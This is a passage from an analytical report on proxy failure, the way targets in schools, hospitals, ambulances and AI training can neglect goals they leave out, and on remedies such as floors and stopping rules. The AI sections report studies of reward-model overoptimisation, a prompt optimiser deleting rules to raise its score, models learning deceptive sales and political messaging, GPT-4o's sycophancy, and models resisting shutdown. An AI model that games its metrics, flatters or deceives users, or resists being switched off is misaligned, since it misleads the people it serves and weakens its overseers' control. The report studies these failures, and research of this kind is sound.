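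The comparison covers only one year's pupils before the change and one year's after, so some other difference between 2001 and 2002 could be responsible. But Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after the 1996 reform and none between 2004 and 2005, when the rules stayed much the same. They also cite case studies of a school in Texas and another in Chicago, where staff deliberately moved help from the weakest pupils to those near the pass mark. The decline among the weakest was very small, so they missed out on other pupils' gains more than they were set back by the law.

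The results for older pupils suggest a reason. After 1996, sixth- and eighth-graders had to reach a personal pass mark to move up a grade, and this mark was much lower than the standard used to judge schools. The estimated effect on the weakest of these pupils was never negative. The pass mark also helps to explain why Jacob, who studied mostly the grades that had one, found gains among weak pupils. A mark within their reach may have led teachers to pay attention to them, or led the pupils to work harder.

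### Faster ambulances and more deaths

Stockholm County runs some ambulances and pays private firms to run others. The firms get a largely fixed sum each year, so they keep whatever they don't spend. The county can fine them if a crew takes more than 90 seconds to set off for an emergency, but it can't fine them for patient deaths.

Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared public and private ambulances from 2009 to 2016. Dispatchers normally send the nearest free ambulance, whoever owns it. They compared patients who called from the same block, about 190 by 140 metres, so that chance largely decided which kind of crew arrived. Private crews set off 8 per cent faster and reached patients 7 per cent faster. But the share of patients who died within three years was 0.42 percentage points higher for private ambulances than for public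 ones, where it was 31 per cent. Knutsson and Tyrefors calculate that the difference means about 420 additional deaths for each year of the service.

Faster arrival is very unlikely to have caused deaths, so the private crews must have done worse at something else. They left 32 per cent more patients at home and recorded fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease, although their patients were no healthier to begin with. For cardiac arrest, which is difficult to miss, the two kinds of crew made the same diagnoses. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the private firms saved money on staff. The firms' employees worked longer hours, had less training on the job and changed employers more often, though some of the evidence on staff quality is statistically weak.

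This is better evidence than a trend line, because patients of both kinds of ambulance lived in the same place and fell ill in the same years. But both kinds of owner worked under similar rules, so the comparison can't show what the response-time rule did. The private firms probably neglected diagnosis to save money rather than time. Their targets were profit and the terms in the contract, and careful assessment of patients was not among them. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that the lost years of healthy life were worth at least a quarter of the service's total cost, considerably more than outsourcing had saved.

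Private ownership doesn't always have this effect. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examined Swedish elderly care, where mortality is also hard to write into a contract. According to Knutsson and Tyrefors, it found lower mortality in private nursing homes than in public ones. Unlike a person with chest pains, who takes whichever ambulance comes, an old person's family can choose the home and may notice bad care.

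### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

England has had a target for waiting times in emergency departments since 2004. Hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, a figure the government later reduced to 95 per cent. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* notes that managers risked losing their jobs over poor compliance. The target seems likely to encourage neglect, since a doctor can meet the deadline by examining a patient less carefully or by admitting someone who doesn't need a bed.

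Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike in patients leaving just before the target's deadline to estimate what would have happened without it. They found that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat them more intensively and admit more of them, yet mortality fell by 14 per cent.

Survival, the goal that matters most, improved even though it was not part of the target. The extra treatment and admissions raised spending, which was also outside the target. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) estimates that the policy prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, at a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. That is about what the health service will pay for a new treatment.

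The reason fewer people died is less certain. On VoxEU, the researchers report that mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, and that they found no such link with admissions. They call this strong evidence, but not proof, that the shorter waits saved lives. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one additional death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. This also suggests that long waits cause deaths, but hospitals with long waits may also be short of staff and beds, which could cause deaths in other ways.

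### Diverted effort and altered figures

Diverting effort to targets threatens untargeted work more than falsifying figures does. A doctor who spends the afternoon on checks that earn a payment has less time for other patients, while writing down a false figure takes almost no time.

Ho and colleagues cite evidence that, in the family doctors' scheme, blood pressure readings that counted for payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year and tended to match the target. Some doctors may have invented readings, but a doctor could get the same result honestly by measuring again until one reading was low enough. The scheme also counted a missing reading as a failure, so a practice could score better just by recording what it already knew.

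Better record-keeping could explain the first year, when paid care rose sharply and unpaid care didn't get worse. It explains the third year less well, because writing down flattering numbers wouldn't make unpaid checks fall behind unless the paperwork took up time.

Chicago's schools changed which pupils counted towards their results. Pupils in some special education programmes didn't count, and after the policy began, the share of pupils in special education rose by between 1 and 3 percentage points, mostly in the weakest schools. Teachers also held more pupils back before they reached the grades with a compulsory pass mark, and in 1997 the proportion repeating second grade doubled. These pupils really were in the classes recorded for them, so an auditor would have found nothing false. Whether the moves hurt them depends on how good the special classes were and whether repeating a year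 helped, which Jacob's data can't show.

Jacob cites his research with the economist Steven Levitt, which found that cheating in classrooms rose substantially after the policy began but could explain only a tiny fraction of the higher scores. He also checked whether pupils were guessing more instead of leaving answers blank, and concluded that this could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the gains.

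Death records are much harder to manipulate than waiting times. A hospital might record that a patient left after three hours and 59 minutes when she left after five, but the false record wouldn't affect whether she survived. So falsified records can't explain the fall in mortality in England or the rise in Stockholm.

### What separates the cases

In these cases, stronger incentives did not go with more neglect, unlike in the lecturer example, where teaching fell steadily as the bonus on papers rose. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, and mortality fell. Family doctors had up to a quarter of their income at stake, and the damage to unpaid care was small. In Stockholm, fines could never exceed 3 per cent of the contract's value, and the damage was severe. But the ambulance firms there also kept whatever they saved on staff. That was a strong incentive apart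 from the fines, so the Stockholm case is slightly weaker evidence against a link between incentives and neglect.

The effect on a neglected goal depends more on whether progress towards the target also helps that goal. A patient with a serious infection is more likely to survive if a doctor sees her sooner, so a hospital that shortens waits to meet a government target also saves lives. But a hospital that cuts its staff costs makes careful diagnosis harder.

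The best evidence for this comes from within the family doctors' scheme, where the reward and the doctors were the same throughout. Ho and colleagues found some evidence that paying doctors for an activity in one group of patients led them to do more of it for others. For example, doctors gave more advice about stopping smoking to patients they weren't paid to advise. Doran and colleagues mention earlier research on small groups of patients, in which unpaid care improved in the first year for conditions in the scheme but not for others. A doctor who has called in a diabetic patient for a paid check can easily do an unpaid one during the same visit, whereas a patient with a condition outside the scheme has to make her own appointment.

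Slack probably matters too, though these studies can't measure it directly. Unpaid care kept up with its trend for a year and then fell behind. We would expect this if practices first used spare time and then took time from other patients. But an overoptimistic trend line would produce the same pattern, because its error would grow each year.

It also helps if someone other than whoever sets the target watches the untargeted work. Families can watch a nursing home, but when an ambulance crew misses a diagnosis, nobody in a position to complain notices. A project described in IFN's *Procure Better* looks at whether tougher requirements in Stockholm's ambulance contracts can solve the problem. If they can, the poor results are due more to a badly written contract than to anything inherent in private ambulances.

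Like the goal-setting experiments, these studies can't show what happened to goals that nobody recorded. Doran and colleagues began with 428 indicators and kept 42, partly because practices' computers held no data on many of the others. The unpaid indicators they kept all covered measurements or prescriptions, and they could find none that covered how patients' health turned out. A target probably does most damage to work that isn't recorded, such as listening to a frightened patient, because it is easy to cut without anyone noticing. If so, the studies understate the neglect by an unknown amount.

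### Is proxy failure an inherent risk?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues make the much more general claim that whenever people or natural processes reward or select on the basis of an imperfect stand-in for a goal, a pressure arises that tends to make the stand-in a worse guide to the goal. They call the result proxy failure, which they say is often only partial, and see the same mechanism in brains, markets and evolution.

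They use "proxy failure" more broadly than this report has so far, where it means that pushing a proxy upwards eventually lowers overall value. A measure can become a worse guide while everyone becomes better off. In Chicago, for example, a rise in a school's maths score after 1996 was a weaker sign of improvement in its pupils' general mathematical ability than before, because some of the rise came from practising the kind of arithmetic in the test. But the pupils did get better at arithmetic, and may not have got worse at anything else.

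The record mostly supports John and colleagues on the broader meaning. Chicago's test scores and the doctors' blood pressure readings both became less trustworthy once something depended on them. The evidence that overall value fell is much weaker, and the best available estimate for England is that people gained. Knutsson and Tyrefors make the strongest case for a fall, but they compare two kinds of provider rather than the same service with and without a target.

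The English result doesn't refute John and colleagues, because they claim only that a pressure exists, and other forces can outweigh it. This makes their claim hard to test, since a bad result can be attributed to the pressure and a good one to whatever outweighed it. Most studies can't settle the matter because they measure how much the targeted measure and the neglected goal changed, while the claim is about how well one predicts the other.

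A better test would compare that relationship before and after a target begins. Suppose that before 2004, English hospitals with shorter waits also had lower mortality among similar patients. If John and colleagues are right, this link should have weakened as managers learned to meet the deadline in ways that didn't help patients, even while overall mortality was falling. A link that stayed just as strong after years of threats to managers' jobs would be evidence against their argument.

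## AI systems trained or instructed on part of what is wanted

AI researchers can copy a model, train one copy on a target and then score both copies on whatever they like, including goals that the training ignored. This lets them isolate the effect of a target better than a health service can, since a health service cannot run the same year both with and without one.

Experiments on AI systems can also separate two problems that field studies tend to mix. The target may leave out a goal, in which case measuring the target more accurately won't protect that goal. The measure may also contain errors that the system learns to exploit, a problem that a perfect measure would remove. Experiments have produced both kinds of failure, though in some cases the untargeted goals improved.

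### True quality under a learned reward

Much of this research began with reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as it is optimised harder against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher.

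They optimised against the small models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the predicted score kept rising.

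Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that d measures how far the model has moved. The gold score closely followed these formulas:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors reduce it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

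Best-of-n sampling over-optimises slowly as n grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks when the program chooses from about 1,400 answers, but the gain would not disappear entirely until it chose from about 200 billion. Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Quality rose further when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

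Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to true quality can't explain the fall, since quality would keep rising if those were the only errors. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

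This is mostly exploitation of a faulty measure, since a language model that optimised the gold score itself would have had no errors to exploit. But a reward model that never learned to detect rambling works much like a target that leaves out brevity, and the researchers compare their curves to those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Their experiment also doesn't capture the gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier project, for example, human raters taught a robotic hand to look as if it was grasping a ball.

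Later work has mostly extended these results. Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only problem. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and his co-authors left open exactly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

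By 2026, developers were also using language models as judges in automated loops, in which a program rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for an agent that checks for missing tax clauses. One test case was mislabelled, so the agent's correct warning counted as a false alarm. The program responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score went up. Correcting the label would have removed the reason to delete the rules.

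### Sales, votes and engagement

Correcting the measure doesn't help if the target itself rewards damage to the other goals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news events. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who saw two messages and chose the one they preferred. The models then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

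Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points.

| Harm | Qwen's gain | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's gain | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
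| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After training, it described the case as silicone, which the product description didn't support. The model was neglecting truthfulness rather than exploiting a faulty measure, because the training was meant to win the audience's choices, and a more accurate count of those choices would still have rewarded the unsupported claim.

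The size of the effect is less certain. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. Many of the harms were also rare. If each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen misrepresented the product in about four more messages than before. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain every change except the two in the last row, which go in opposite directions.

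Llama's posts became both more engaging and more accurate. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, so it may have had more room to improve. Qwen's sales pitches also don't fit a simple trade-off, since misrepresentation rose while sales hardly changed. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training process rather than from what the audience rewarded. Researchers could test this by training a third copy on winners picked at random.

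El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training achieved its target, but participants chose the product they would rather buy, so their choices don't show which pitch was true.

A study of a real platform found a similar gap between what holds people's attention and what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more emotional and hostile posts about their political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They also didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. A ranking could predict engagement very well and still have this problem,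 because people engage with things they would rather not have seen.

Ranking posts by what people said they wanted reduced the angry and partisan content. But it may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with, so the new target also seems to leave out a goal. The comparison with a chronological feed doesn't show whether a feed optimised less strongly for engagement would have pleased users more than either one.

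### A new signal in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

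Adding a new signal can reduce the main signal's influence even if the existing weights stay the same. If the main signal has a weight of 8 and the others total 2, it makes up 80 per cent of the score. Adding a signal with a weight of 4 reduces the main signal's share to 57 per cent, and the score becomes a mis-weighted proxy. The feedback buttons were also a faulty measure of what was good for people, because people sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

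The checks before launch had similar gaps. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, but judged the trial partly by the same buttons, and also by users' preferences and how much they used the model. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company launched the model because users seemed to like it. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the harm may have come from how the changes interacted.

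OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can test automatically whether code works, but not whether it is well documented or easy to maintain. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed all the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

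| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't do its main job | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded attempts in which it had found the human solution online, so it hadn't cheated. The submissions that passed had mostly achieved what the tests measured but fallen short on the rest of what was wanted. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original programmers took for a whole task.

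The table doesn't suggest that the agent gave up quality to pass the tests. Although four is a very small sample, submissions that passed were about as well documented and formatted as those that failed, and the tests were a poor guide to the qualities they didn't measure.

In a larger study, METR (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

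Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. In a small check, METR found this problem in only 1 of 27 tasks, so it doesn't explain the gap there.

In METR's sample, the qualities that the tests didn't measure often improved from one model to the next. We would expect them to get worse if developers had been training their models to pass tests at the expense of everything else. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many submissions went from failing the tests to having poor code quality as their only problem, and the main improvement in Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. The test pass rate may have risen faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted submissions, but the evidence is weak, and the difference mostly disappears if we count only the models that were the best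 of their time.

Neither study shows what training on tests does, because METR compared finished models that differ in many ways. METR also gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Someone could learn more by training two copies of one model, one on tests alone and the other on tests and maintainers' reviews, and then having new maintainers review the code from both.

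### Neglect with every goal in view

Language models can neglect even goals that affect their score, unlike the optimiser in the theorems about partial targets. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple 100-step tasks, ran each task ten times, and told the models after every step how they were doing on each goal.

In one task, the model divided up to 10 units a step between two totals, A and B. Each extra unit earned less than the one before, and there was a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 onwards it gave everything to A. It finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. By the task's formulas, it earned about 0.9 for the extra units in its last step and incurred 460 in penalties.

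The model's own score was terrible, so it wasn't exploiting a faulty measure, and nobody had left out a goal. The models often did well for many steps before they drifted, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose also rule out the explanation that they simply didn't understand the task. A hint about the need for balance helped but didn't prevent every failure.

In another task, the models had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within a few units of the target but raised the second to about 11,000. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control, so the difficulty seems to be handling two goals at once.

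The models may be copying the pattern of their own recent actions, so that after a few steps in favour of A they keep favouring it. Another possible explanation is that developers train them on weighted sums, which often favour an extreme. An experimenter could test the first explanation by replacing the record of a model's past actions with a balanced one and seeing whether the model recovers. The study doesn't show how common the failures are, because it presents selected runs and no overall rates. Both models date from 2024 and were small for their time, so newer ones may do better.

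### Training on several goals at once

Developers can train a model to be both helpful and harmless, but the two goals may interfere with each other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models on one of these goals and others on both. The models trained on both were often worse than those trained on one. The researchers also found units inside the models that promoted helpful behaviour and others that promoted harmless behaviour, and each kind often suppressed the other. A measure that includes every goal may therefore measure each one less accurately.

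Some of the conflict may come from how developers train the models. A small training step can raise a weighted sum of two goals while making one of them worse, even if another step would have improved both. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method that stops only when no small step would improve every goal. They tested it on models from three families and report better trade-offs than earlier methods in summarising text and answering safely.

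This resembles the rule in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, where firms accepted only changes that harmed no goal and got stuck. But those firms could change only 24 decisions, one at a time, whereas a language model has billions of adjustable numbers. With two goals, some small change to those numbers improves both unless the best directions for the two goals are exactly opposite or one goal is already at a peak.

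*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict because each training question tends to involve only one of them. For example, a bare request for something dangerous leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and useful. The researchers used questions that involve several goals and raised the average reward across helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness by 4.6 per cent. When they trained on the goals one after another, single goals improved by 5 to 12.4 per cent, and harmlessness stayed above 97 per cent.

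If this holds up, the earlier models were inside the frontier, and much of the apparent trade-off was avoidable. But Gao and his co-authors showed that a higher reward does not always mean a better answer, so people would also need to judge the answers.

Researchers want to map the whole frontier so that each user can choose a balance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies how to train a single model that takes the weights as an input and adjusts its answers to them. If a goal has a weight of zero, improving it does not raise the score, so the model may stop short of the frontier, at a point where that goal could still improve without making the others worse.

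A frontier plotted by maximising weighted sums is poor evidence of the frontier's real shape, because the true maxima of weighted sums never lie on a stretch that curves inward. More basically, a frontier for average scores should bulge outward or be straight anyway, because a company can divide its users between two models. Suppose one model scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 10. Sending half the users to each gives an average of 5 on both goals, so the frontier can't dip below the straight line between the two models.

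But no single user gets a balanced answer from this arrangement. If a good answer needs some of both qualities, so that its value is the product of its two scores, every answer here is worth 0, while a model that scored only 4 on each goal would give answers worth 16. A plot of averages would show the model scoring 4 on each as worse. Researchers who want to know whether one answer can be both helpful and harmless should therefore combine the scores for each answer before averaging.

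## Ways to limit the damage, and what each requires

A head of department who can't measure everything can still limit the harm a publication target does to the department's other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker bonuses and redesigned jobs for people, while other remedies apply to any optimiser, human or not. These other remedies differ mainly in what somebody has to know or control, and those with the strongest guarantees tend to need the same information people lacked when they settled for a partial target.

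### Holding the remainder fixed

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the optimiser to change anything outside its target. Suppose the website in their example must keep diversity and well-being at their present levels, and its designers define its score as overall value with those two goals at those levels. As long as the two goals stay there, the score equals overall value, so whatever raises one raises the other (their Proposition 2).

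The proposition rules out a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. A site that starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) can use its spare attention to reach the best outcome, as in the earlier example. A site that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) has no spare attention, so it can't improve on 16 under this rule, even though 20 is feasible.

It is hard to keep goals constant when nobody measures them or has even listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention earlier proposals to penalise an AI system for any large change to the world, compared with a world in which the system didn't exist. Such a penalty would protect goals that nobody had thought of, but it would also discourage good side effects. For example, English hospitals treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them after the waiting-time target began. A rule against changing anything except waiting times would have prevented both changes, and more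 patients might have died as a result.

### Setting minimum levels

A less rigid rule lets the neglected goals fall, but only to a set floor. The table shows the website's results if it maximises revenue and engagement quality with the same floor under each of the other two goals.

| Floor | Each targeted goal | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 17.56 |
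| 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |

Even a very low floor helps a lot. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 1.86 to overall value, because the exchange rate is so bad at the end of the frontier. The floor doesn't have to be precise, since any floor from 3 to 6 gets within 6 per cent of the best value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that an optimiser that optimises fully will reduce each neglected goal to its minimum. A university that requires at least two hours a week for seeing students should therefore expect two hours. It would do better to set the minimum at the level it wants than at the lowest level it could tolerate.

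Setting a floor on one goal can also lead to outcomes that maximising a weighted sum never would. On the inward-curving frontier √x + √y = 10, someone who maximises x while keeping y at 25 or more ends up at (25, 25). That is the best point on the frontier if overall value is the product of the two goals, but the worst if it is their sum.

Enforcing a floor requires someone who can tell whether a goal is above it. This is usually easier than measuring the goal exactly, just as a pass-or-fail inspection is easier than a ranking. But the optimiser then has a reason to satisfy the inspector rather than protect the goal. Floors also protect only the goals that people remember to list. That list can get long, because an optimiser may keep finding absurd ways to score well, as Hitch's navy did against submarines.

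### Changing the target as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider replacing the target from time to time. Their method uses each goal's sensitivity, the value of a little more budget spent on it. For goal i, this is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is overall value, C is cost and sᵢ is the goal's level. On the website, the goals at the lowest levels are the most sensitive.

Suppose the designers can target at most two goals at once. According to Theorem 3, they should pick the two with the highest sensitivities, which at (1, 1, 7, 7) are revenue and engagement quality. Any sufficiently small step that raises the target then also raises overall value, provided the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning it takes from neglected goals only what it needs for the targeted ones.

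The guarantee holds only near the starting point, because sensitivities change as the goals move. In Proposition 4, the designers therefore check again at regular intervals and update the target. If the optimiser moves slowly enough between checks, overall value rises at every stage.

This scheme fails if the optimiser is wasteful, because it could raise its score by destroying most of the site's diversity for a tiny rise in revenue. Proposition 3 is that designers who must guard against the worst such optimiser can do no better than switch it off immediately, which gains them nothing. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because the model sets no limit on how much a wasteful optimiser can destroy between one check and the next.

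The scheme can also get stuck when the optimiser is efficient. Suppose the site is at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where overall value is 17.54. The first three goals tie for the highest sensitivity, but the designers can target only two of them. If they choose the first two, the optimiser might take budget from the third, which is worth just as much, instead of from the overfunded fourth.

Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining the changing target with the rule against side effects. The designers target the most sensitive goal and the least sensitive one, and hold the others fixed. The optimiser can then only move budget between those two goals, and it stops when they are equally sensitive.

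| Goals in the target | Outcome | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 3, 8.54) | 17.54 |
| First and fourth | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.81 |
| First and second | (5, 5, 3, 6.40) | 19.40 |
| Third and fourth | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible outcome. The proof assumes compactness and no increasing returns in either value or cost, which rules out frontiers that curve inward.

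Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this method needs. Any goal might enter the target at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. To find the sensitivities, they must also know how much each goal adds to overall value and hold the other goals constant, including those they can't measure. If people could do all this, Neth sees little reason for them to use a proxy.

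There might still be a reason to measure only some goals at a time if measurement is expensive rather than impossible. The designers need to know which goals are the most and least sensitive, but not the exact figures, and they need to measure only two goals closely at a time. A university could review its teaching thoroughly one year and its research the next. This is like taking goals in turn, except that the most neglected goal always goes next. It doesn't help with goals that nobody can measure at any price, but Neth accepts the broader point that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

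### Stopping when overall value falls

Neth discusses a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and start to maximise it. They can't measure overall value, but they have a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again.

This only prevents a long decline. It doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things might get worse straight away. On an inward frontier, it can also stop people from reaching something much better. In the earlier example, where a push from (4, 64) first lowers the sum from 68 to 50 and then raises it to 100, they would stop at the first step.

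Neth mainly worries that people may not know which way overall value is moving, especially if the effects of the target are delayed. Suppose the website starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and raises revenue and engagement quality by 0.5 each month, while diversity and well-being fall along the frontier. Overall value peaks at 20 in month 8. A designer who sees the decline as it happens stops in month 9, when overall value is 19.89. If the figures arrive three months late, she doesn't see month 9's decline until month 12, when overall value is back at its starting level of 16.

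She also has to know why overall value is falling. Neth gives the examples of a natural disaster and of hostile people who do more harm than the target does good, where stopping would make things worse. Good luck can also hide the damage from a bad target. A website can partly solve this problem by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old ranking and comparing the two groups, but the comparison would miss harm that spreads to everyone, such as a more hostile public debate.

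Finally, the optimiser has to stop when told. Neth notes that a government may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing target. He also cites evidence that some language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it would be easier to build AI systems that accept being switched off than to design the ideal proxy for every situation.

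### Stopping before overall value can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that works even if nobody can observe overall value. The rule only requires someone to specify how wrong the proxy could be.

One way to describe an AI system's behaviour is by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every reward corresponds to a direction in the space of behaviours, and the system's score is how far its behaviour lies in that direction. The proxy reward's error is the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order.

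At first, the system can head straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the system reaches the limit of what is possible and has to turn and slide along it. The rule comes from asking when this could start to do harm:

1. Suppose the system is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Its score rises at cos φ times the full rate.
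2. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to the direction of travel.
3. The true reward falls if that angle is more than 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ.
4. The system should therefore stop when its score rises at less than sin θ times the full rate.

For instance, if the proxy could be wrong by 30 degrees, the system should stop when each further unit of change in its behaviour brings less than half the reward it would bring without constraints on that behaviour.

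The same geometry applies to the website, because its overall value is a plain sum. A target that adds up two of the four goals is 45 degrees away from the sum of all four. Given that angle, the rule stops the site at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best outcome. If the designers feared an error of 60 degrees, they would stop too early, at (3.54, 3.54, 6.12, 6.12). If they wrongly believed the error was at most 30 degrees, they would stop too late, at (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54). Overall value is 19.32 in both cases, compared with 20 at the best outcome, so a moderate mistake about the angle reduces it only slightly here.

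But the rule depends on progress per unit of change in all four goals together, so the designers would still have to measure how much diversity and well-being had changed. For an AI system, the relevant change is in its behaviour. Researchers can estimate this change by watching the system act, though Karwowski and his co-authors warn that the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of resources to produce.

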